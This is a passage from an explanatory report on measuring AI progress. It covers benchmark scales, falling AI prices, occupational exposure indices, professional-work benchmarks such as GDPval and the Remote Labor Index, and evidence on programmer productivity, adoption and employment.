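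Small differences near the ceiling can also matter a great deal. If a bank uses AI to process a million payments, raising the model's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it cuts the number of mistakes from 10,000 to 1,000. Under one standard estimate of how performance depends on compute, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, so a developer on a fixed budget would be slow to match the more accurate model. When a contract goes to the bidder with the best model, even a tiny lead can be worth the whole contract. The distinction between meek and mighty metrics doesn't cover such contests, because the reward depends on rank.

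The choice of metric also affects what export controls on AI chips can be expected to achieve. If the value of a capability keeps rising with performance, the controls can keep a rival behind for as long as they remain in force, but if the value levels off, they only delay the rival. Both conclusions assume that leading developers keep increasing their spending exponentially and that most technical progress reaches everyone. If the leaders kept their discoveries secret, developers with fixed budgets would take much longer to catch up, even on a metric that levels off.

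### How much evidence the trends rest on

In August 2026, Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from public records and concluded that the data couldn't support the forecast without strong extra assumptions. He published an audit of the data instead, covering 62 AI systems (27 closed and 35 with open weights) and 12 benchmark versions.

Forecasters often extend a trend between training compute and capability, which requires measures of both for the same systems. Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a 50% time horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, and none of the 35 open systems had a time horizon from METR. These gaps depend on what companies disclose and which models METR tests, so a forecaster can't safely assume that the missing systems resemble the seven.

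The record also depends heavily on one organization. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. By a standard measure of concentration, this is equivalent to having fewer than two equally large sources. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative, all 52 results could be wrong in the same direction. However, part of this concentration comes from Costa's selection. He chose systems for a study of compute and time horizons, and he doesn't claim they represent the whole field.

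Costa also found that the choice of scale affects whether a new benchmark can continue an old one. He compared six models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On a scale based on the odds of a correct answer, a gain of one unit on the old test went with a gain of 0.98 on the new one, so the new test looked like the old one with harder questions. The figure was 1.3 in plain percentages and almost 2 on a scale that used the logarithm of the score. With only six models, he could reliably detect a difference between the gains on the two tests only if it was about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 to 31 models.

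### What a dollar of AI buys

Money avoids some of these problems. It has a true zero, and every dollar is the same size, so it makes sense to say that a price has halved. But researchers have to choose what to price, and they have variously used a token, a benchmark score and a completed task.

Companies usually charge for their models by the million tokens, which are short pieces of text, often words or parts of words. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a Stanford estimate that the price of a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of tokens of equal quality fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

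Cheaper tokens don't always make a task cheaper, because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. When two models look for the mistake in a contract, the one with the lower price per token can still cost more to use if it writes enough extra tokens.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Tokens per attempt | 2,000 | 30,000 |
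| Cost per attempt | $0.02 | $0.06 |
| Success rate | 30% | 90% |
| Average cost per mistake found | $0.067 | $0.067 |

The price per token has fallen by 80%, but the cost of an attempt has tripled and the cost of a success hasn't changed. The last row applies only if someone can recognize a wrong answer for free and try again. If a lawyer has to check every answer, the newer model is much cheaper overall, because it needs fewer attempts and the lawyer has fewer answers to check.

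AI agents work through a task in many steps, and the number of tokens they use can be hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents are much more expensive than a chat because they repeatedly feed the same material into the model. Token use varied widely between tasks and even between runs of the same task, and using more tokens didn't raise the success rate. Cost also depends on the model. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that work with data, a task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with a GLM model at October list prices, a difference of more than 150-fold.

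In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, including any extra tokens a model uses. They found that this cost fell much more slowly than the price per token in Epoch AI's earlier study. They attribute the difference partly to the tokens that reasoning models use and partly to having studied a later period, from April 2024 to November 2025.

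Epoch AI has since counted tokens too. In a September 2026 report, its researchers Luke Emberson and David Roodman found the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. One of OpenAI's o3 models reached a certain score on a graduate-level science test for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for about $0.0004 per question.

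How fast costs fall depends on how new the capability is. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that costs fall by 66% a quarter when models first reach a score, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, those rates amount to 75-fold and 5-fold declines. A study that follows recent records will therefore find a much faster fall than one that follows older abilities. A task has no price until a model can do it, so a price series can't record when AI first becomes able to do it.

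### Why the price series disagree

How researchers average prices matters as much as what they price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores. Suppose a company sells a model for $5 per million tokens, then releases a much better one at the same price. A matched-model index tracks each model's own price, so it shows no change. A hedonic index estimates the price of a given level of quality at each date, so it shows that quality has become cheaper.

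Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% a year and the hedonic index by about 40%. The average posted price rose slightly, so the hedonic index's whole decline came from better models. Half of that decline came in two months, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 the hedonic index didn't fall.

| What the series measures | Period | Fall in price |
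|---|---|---|
| Price per token at GPT-3.5's level (Stanford) | November 2022 to October 2024 | About 19-fold a year |
| Price per token at various levels (Epoch AI) | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold a year |
| Cost of a benchmark score (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold a year |
| Cost of a benchmark score with the cheapest model (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 13-fold a year |
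| Average price per token, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold a year |

Epoch AI's 13-fold decline applies to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu averages over all the models on sale. This explains only part of the difference, because even the lowest price per token among the more capable models in Zhu's data fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on how capable the models had to be. The rest of the difference probably reflects differences in period, performance level and the number of tokens that models use.

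Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task. The first version of the paper, in August 2026, reported a result, but Zhu withdrew it in a November revision because the data couldn't show whether the price had risen or fallen. Zhu had token counts only from July and August 2026 and had to apply them to earlier months. The withdrawal doesn't contradict Epoch AI's finding, since Zhu's data on tasks include only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest at some level of performance.

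Measuring progress in dollars doesn't remove the scale problem either. To hold quality constant, a hedonic index requires a measure of how much better one model is than another. Zhu found signs that six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the quality scale may have leaked into the models' training data. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the gaps between their capability estimates. As a result, the calculation that takes those estimates at face value showed prices falling by 32% a year instead of 59%.

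These differences affect economic statistics because statisticians calculate growth in real output by dividing the growth in spending by the change in prices. If spending on AI doubles in a year, real output grows by 115% with Zhu's matched-model index, by 233% with the hedonic index and by 2,500% with Epoch AI's rate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in its consumer price index, without a hedonic adjustment. Using the same method for AI services would miss most of the improvement.

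A fall in the price of AI doesn't necessarily mean that the cost of producing it has fallen as much. Companies may be accepting smaller profits on older abilities while spending more on new ones. Hindustan Times cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the cost of training the leading language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, combines hours and dollars in one measure. Its "affordable" time horizon is the longest task that a model has a better-than-even chance of completing for less than a set fraction of what a person would cost. For example, if a lawyer charges $400 for a four-hour job and the limit is a tenth, the model must do it for less than $40. Redwood found that horizons grow just as fast with this limit as without it, so higher spending per task doesn't explain their growth. However, the long tasks that models complete may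 be unusually cheap ones, since models still fail most other long tasks.

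## How much paid work can AI do?

Most of the benchmarks used to calculate time horizons and the ECI test programming, mathematics and science, which make up only a small part of paid work. To estimate how much paid work AI could affect, economists use exposure indices, which are based on ratings of whether AI could help with the tasks in each occupation. Since 2025, AI developers and research groups have also given models samples of professional work and had the results judged against people's work. These tests measure what AI actually did, but they include only a few hundred tasks, whereas the indices cover nearly every job but rely on opinions about what AI can do.

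### How economists rate occupations

Early indices rated whole occupations or the abilities they require. In 2017, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne labeled some US occupations by how easily machines could take them over, then used a classifier to label the rest. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans linked advances in AI to the abilities listed for each occupation in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. If AI gets better at reading, for example, jobs that depend on reading comprehension get a higher score. Economists can use scores like these to rank occupations but can't convert them into hours of work.

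*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) reviewed earlier methods and proposed a rule based on time. A task is exposed if a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot such as ChatGPT is enough to save that time, and exposed with added software if someone would first have to build a tool around the model, such as one that searches a firm's own files.

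Suppose a paralegal has ten equally important tasks. Three are directly exposed, four are exposed with added software, and three, such as delivering papers to a court, are not exposed. The main version of the index gives the second group half weight, because the software requires extra investment:

exposure = 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5

If all ten of the paralegal's tasks take equally long and AI halves the time needed for the seven exposed ones, it would save 35% of the paralegal's hours, not 50%, even though the job scores 0.5. A job in which all ten tasks need new software would also score 0.5, though a chatbot alone would save little time in it.

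"GPTs are GPTs" (2023) estimates how much of the work that O*NET lists for 1,016 occupations could be done faster with a large language model. People and GPT-4 each judged whether a model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality, either by itself or with additional software built on it. The results depend heavily on how much weight is given to tasks that require the additional software.

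| What counts as exposed | Average score, human raters | Average score, GPT-4 | US workers in occupations that score above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exposure only | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| Direct exposure, plus half of exposure with added software | 30% | 34% | 19% |
| Both in full | 46% | 55% | 49% |

A newspaper could therefore report from the same study that AI threatens to transform the jobs of 3% of workers or of 49%.

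The labels are also rough. People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was directly exposed for 81% of tasks. But each labeled only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters who picked that many at random would agree on 75%. Many of the human raters had experience reviewing AI output for OpenAI but no experience of the occupations they rated, and they mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. For example, O*NET lists "execute sales or other financial transactions" both for casino cashiers, who hand over money in person, and for online merchants, who need only a computer.

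### Why exposure scores go out of date

Exposure is a judgment about what is technically possible. No model had to do the tasks, so the scores aren't evidence that AI can do them reliably. The rule leaves out what the AI costs to run, and Eloundou and colleagues didn't forecast when firms would adopt it. Exposure also doesn't distinguish between replacing workers and helping them. If AI halves the time a translator needs for each page, her employer may order twice as many pages or employ half as many translators, and her exposure score is the same in both cases. Economists still use such scores to forecast growth and to choose which jobs to examine for effects on employment.

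The 2023 scores are also based on the technology of early 2023. The raters assumed a text-only chatbot and treated image tools as added software. Suppose companies have since built the software the paralegal's four tasks needed, and newer models can help with one of the other three. A new rating would be 0.8, but an economist using the old data would still find 0.5.

Rating the tasks again would only partly solve the problem. A task counts in full once a chatbot halves the time it takes, so a later model that does the whole task alone doesn't raise the score. Like scores on a saturated benchmark, an index with this rule eventually stops rising even if models keep improving.

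*The Iceberg Index* (2025) comes closer than earlier projects to tracking changes in AI capability. It measures the exposure of 151 million workers to more than 13,000 AI tools already in use. Updating its catalog of tools would add new products, but a capability counts only after someone has built it into a tool, so the index lags behind the best models.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET. They found that AI mostly improves gradually on many tasks at once, rather than suddenly mastering a few kinds at a time. If they are right, the 2023 scores are probably too low for most jobs that involve text. The study covers only tasks suited to language models, so it can't show how quickly AI is becoming able to do other work.

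### Tests built from professional work

Three tests compare AI with professional standards more directly. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents projects that clients had bought from freelancers. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The table combines their results with later scores from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

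| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals, drawing on their own work | Completed projects from the freelance site Upwork | Bankers, consultants and lawyers |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 | 480 |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Graders | Experts in the occupation | Human evaluators who take the client's view | An AI model with a list of required facts |
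| Standard | As good as or better than the professional's work | As good as or better than the freelancer's work | Correct on the first attempt |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) | 24% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Latest score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |

OpenAI researchers chose the occupations for GDPval by selecting the highest-earning mainly digital ones in each of the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote for a client. Graders saw the human and AI versions without labels and usually spent over an hour on each comparison.

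Experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they favored the model's version in 23% of their ratings, called it bad or catastrophic in 29%, and considered it usable but weaker than the human version in most of the rest.

OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's score itself, and its September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't include a GDPval result for the new model. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* covers newer models but compares them with each other, so its ratings don't measure how often a model matches a professional. Claude Opus 5.5 led in late November with 1,866 points, but the next two models were within ten points of it, well inside the margin of error. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on an earlier version of the test. On the usual scale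 for such ratings, that gap means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol. Astra also took only about half as many steps per task, which may have contributed to its lower rating.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from six of 240 projects to 38 (15.8%) in less than a year. Import AI (2026) gives the latest score as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

Some of the increase came from better testing conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the original evaluations had a one-hour limit and provided little of the software the projects required. The recent ones allowed up to 24 hours and supplied more than 30 professional applications, along with a second AI agent that critiqued the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The models also clearly improved. Under the new conditions, Fable 5 completed about twice as many projects as Claude Opus 4.8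 and two and a half times as many as GPT-5.5, although it had a larger budget because it costs more to run.

That budget was $150 a project. If Fable 5 had spent all of it every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the $600 clients paid for the average project. The actual cost is lower because most attempts didn't use the full budget, but a client would still have to find the one result in six that was good enough.

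The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.3%. Some flaws are hard to find without professional software. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen.

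APEX-Agents also relies on an AI judge, but the grading is easier because about 90% of the tasks require only a written answer, which the judge checks against a list of facts. One task is to decide whether a company's data breach exposed personal data under European law. The model has to find the relevant documents in a file system that also contains an unrelated client's records and privacy laws from other jurisdictions.

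*The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier APEX test, which used 400 cases from banking, consulting, law and primary care medicine. GPT-5 had the highest score, 67%. On APEX-Agents, the newer GPT-5.2 scored no more than 24%. The tasks in APEX-Agents are different, and its designers used AI to make some of them harder, so the lower score doesn't mean that models got worse. For the same reason, Claude Opus 4.6's score of 30% isn't an estimate of the share of a banker's or lawyer's work it could do.

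### Why one model can score both 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval tasks but completed only 6.3% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5, an earlier model, also scored much higher on GDPval (39%) than on the Remote Labor Index (1.7%, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*).

Success rates on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as projects got longer, so length probably isn't the main reason models did worse on its freelance projects than on GDPval tasks. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long coding and digital art projects in minutes. On GDPval, however, they did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. The freelance projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks on average, but a few very long projects raise that average. Scale AI, which helped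 build the index, gives a median of 11.5 hours.

Differences in the information supplied probably don't explain much of the gap either. Both tests give the model everything it needs, and neither lets it ask the client questions. GDPval's instructions can even specify where to find a figure and how to format the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions by more than half, GPT-5 did worse. GDPval scores may therefore overstate how well models would do ordinary office work, where people often have to figure out what their manager wants. But freelancers also tend to get a fairly complete brief, so this matters less when comparing GDPval with the Remote Labor Index.

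Both standards require work at least as good as a person's, but this may be harder to achieve on the Remote Labor Index because many of its projects have several parts. One project requires a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations. If an AI had a 75% chance of getting each of these six parts right, independently of the others, it would complete the project only 18% of the time. A single visible flaw can also spoil a design. Fable 5's engagement ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional.

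The biggest difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is probably the kind of work they include. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval as mostly research and writing, which language models are good at. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results evaluators can see or hear, so it has many 3D designs, videos and pieces of music, which models are worse at. Models also had to use substitutes for some standard programs, such as Photoshop, because those programs don't run on that test's operating system. A fairer comparison would apply the same standard to similar work in both tests.

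Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index estimates the share of paid work that AI can do. GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, confidential personal information or communication with other people. The Remote Labor Index leaves out most office work.

### From a good score to time saved

A model that matches professionals on most tasks can still save much less time than its score suggests, because someone has to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the effect for an expert who lets the model try once, reviews the result and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough:

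expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − success rate) × expert's time

The public tasks took an expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's output took 109. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes and succeeded 39% of the time. If the expert reviewed its output and did the task themselves when it failed, the expected time was 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. Although GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the expert, using it would have made the expert only 1.12 times as fast. Using the older GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, would have slowed the expert down.

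With GPT-5.5's success rate and the same times, the formula implies that the expert would work 2.3 times as fast and would spend more than 60% of the remaining time on review. Even a model that always succeeded would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast. The real gain could be larger if experts learned to review faster or corrected weak drafts instead of starting again. It could also be smaller, since the formula doesn't account for serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

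These figures are calculated without observing people at work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) criticizes GDPval and APEX for this, because they grade only the model's output and don't measure how much people accomplish with its help. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores highly to change jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

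## What do data on productivity, adoption and jobs show so far?

Software development offers the best evidence on how much people accomplish with AI, because programmers adopted it early and their tools record nearly everything they do. There is less evidence for work that is less like programming, and estimates for the whole economy still rely heavily on what workers report about themselves.

### Do programmers work faster with AI?

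*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had forecast a 39% reduction and machine learning experts a 38% reduction.

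The trial is now mainly of historical interest. It tested tools from before mid-2025 on people who knew their projects unusually well, and fewer than half of them had used the main AI code editor before.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. This time, AI cut the time per task by 18% for programmers who had been in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. By then, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

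Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the gain. Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves nothing, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the programmer submits only the nine short tasks, the experiment shows no effect. METR therefore considers its new estimates a likely lower bound. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part.

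Self-reported gains are much higher. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day, but the chart may add little to the project. Epoch AI similarly argues that counting the hours AI-written code would have taken by hand overstates the gain, because some of that code would not have been worth writing without AI.

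Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

### A company that asked for twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a batch of changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

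Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, but some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI, and most of the remaining gain came as the developer used it more.

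The study's main weakness is that developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so heavy AI use may be a result of having more work rather than the cause of it. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who haven't yet adopted AI, give average effects of 14% and 18%, but neither estimate is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods underestimate AI's effect because they attribute the rapid growth of early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI.

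Engineers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make it less likely that engineers gamed the target, but they don't measure how useful the added code was.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. METR's 2025 trial used mature projects, so the age of the code may explain part of the difference between the two studies, along with better models. He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than an industry average, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit what its engineers spent on it. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

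### Where the gain gets lost

When engineers produce more code, reviewers have more to check. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo didn't rise, although that measure would miss many defects.

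*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the gain at one stage carries over to the next. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Each developer who adopted an AI tool was matched with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer programmers used AI. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

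| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues estimated how easily more output from one stage can make up for limited human effort at the next. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra code is useless unless people also do more reviewing and testing. The estimate is 0.25, which is close to that extreme. If code and human effort matter equally, the formula for a single stage is:

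output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. Suppose code and human effort both start at 1, and human effort stays there. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten raises output by 26%, and adding more code can't raise it further. If this output then goes through a second stage of the same kind, the final gain can't exceed 10%. The limit is higher if programmers use the time they save on coding to review and test.

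Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the marketplaces. Either the additional apps aren't very good, or people need longer to find them.

The study excludes most software that companies build for their own use, where AI could be more valuable. It also compares developers with others from a year earlier, so anything else that changed in that year can affect the result.

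### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies report much larger gains. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said AI let them produce four times as much. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and expects that the true gain in March was below fourfold.

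METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives:

research output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the old level

Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI probably helps least with the most important code. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

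His reasoning also conflicts with the low elasticity that Demirer and colleagues found. In Kwa's model, an elasticity of 0.3 would mean that AI makes coding 114 times as fast and that researchers spend only 3.5% of their time on it. He considers this implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5. However, Demirer and colleagues' estimate describes stages of software production, while Kwa's describes coding and the rest of research. Lines of code may also be a poor measure to start from. In the GitHub data, they rose 17-fold while commits rose less than threefold. If Anthropic's new code takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a rough figure from METR's first trial, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

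Anthropic has since introduced a different measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work reached AL5.

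OpenAI reports that its agents complete 46% of the research tasks they receive that would take a person two to four hours. Anthropic reports that AI leads 26% of all its work. These figures can't be compared, because a company that gave its agents only a few easy tasks would score high on OpenAI's measure and low on Anthropic's. Neither figure measures a productivity gain, because a task that AI leads may still have to wait for a person's approval or for computing power.

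Both companies also assess themselves. Anthropic based its index on internal records, including Slack messages. METR reviewed a separate staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that almost all evidence on automated AI research currently depends on what companies choose to release.

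### How widely firms and people use AI

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. Until late 2025, it asked only whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. The bureau then asked about AI in any business function, and the share rose to about 17%. A firm that used ChatGPT only to write job advertisements could answer no to the first question and yes to the second. A graph that joins the two series would therefore show a sharp rise in adoption, mostly because the wording changed.

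Counting the firms that use AI also misses large differences in how much they use it. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) tracks spending by customers of Ramp, which provides business payment cards and expense software. In October 2026, the median firm spent $16 per employee on AI, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was $10,200. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, so AI may be starting to spread beyond programming. But Ramp's customers aren't a representative sample of American businesses.

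Studies of different AI products find different patterns of use. Anthropic finds that people use Claude mostly for a limited set of tasks, many of them related to coding. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI and academia, found that about 4% of messages from consumer accounts were about programming and around 70% were unrelated to work. Use also varies greatly between countries. In Anthropic's September 2025 report, Singapore's use of Claude was 4.6 times the level expected for its working-age population, while India's was 0.27 times the level expected for its own.

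AI can be widely used and still raise output only slightly. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million commits on GitHub. The paper estimates that AI wrote 29% of new functions in the United States but raised the number of code contributions by only 3.6%. Much of the AI's code presumably replaced code that programmers would have written themselves.

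### Has AI cost people their jobs?

The clearest sign of lost jobs is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for millions of US workers. The first version, from August 2025, compared jobs with high and low AI exposure scores. It found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the most exposed jobs had held steady or grown.

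The economists adjusted for changes that affected a whole firm, so a general hiring freeze can't explain the result, but a freeze that fell mainly on junior programmers could. Around the time ChatGPT appeared, interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The payroll records also don't show who used AI.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of AI chatbots, then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The workers reported saving only about 3% of their time. The main weakness is that the surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, before agents could do hours of work on their own. And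 since the people surveyed already had jobs, their pay and hours can't show whether firms had stopped hiring beginners.

The two results are compatible because AI could make it much harder to start a career while barely changing overall employment. For example, if people under 26 held 8% of an occupation's jobs, a 13% fall in their employment would reduce its total employment by only about 1%.

### How much output has AI added?

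Economists can't observe what the economy would be like without AI, so they often add up the time workers say it saves them. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that US workers who used generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their work hours. The average across all workers, including those who didn't use it, was 1.4%. If workers spent the saved time as productively as the rest of their day, productivity would rise by about 1.1%.

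This estimate has the same weakness as METR's survey, because people may not know how much time AI saves them. They may also spend some of the saved time on longer breaks. But even if the figure is right, a 1.1% increase over the two years after ChatGPT's release is only about half a percentage point a year. US productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next, so no one could identify the effect from the official totals alone.

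Official statistics may also miss some of what AI adds. When a company writes software for its own use, US statisticians value it mainly by what it cost to make. If AI lets two engineers build a system that used to take ten, the recorded investment can fall even though the company gets the same software. GDP also misses most private use of ChatGPT, since it doesn't count the value people get from a free service.

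Another part of the gain may come later. He and colleagues point out that heavy spending on computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganized their work and trained their staff. National accounts record most of that effort as a cost rather than an investment, so productivity can look worse while firms are learning to use a new technology and better afterward. This could be happening with AI, but the measured effect would also be small if AI had done little, so the argument becomes convincing only if the delayed gains arrive.

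### Do the findings favor either side?

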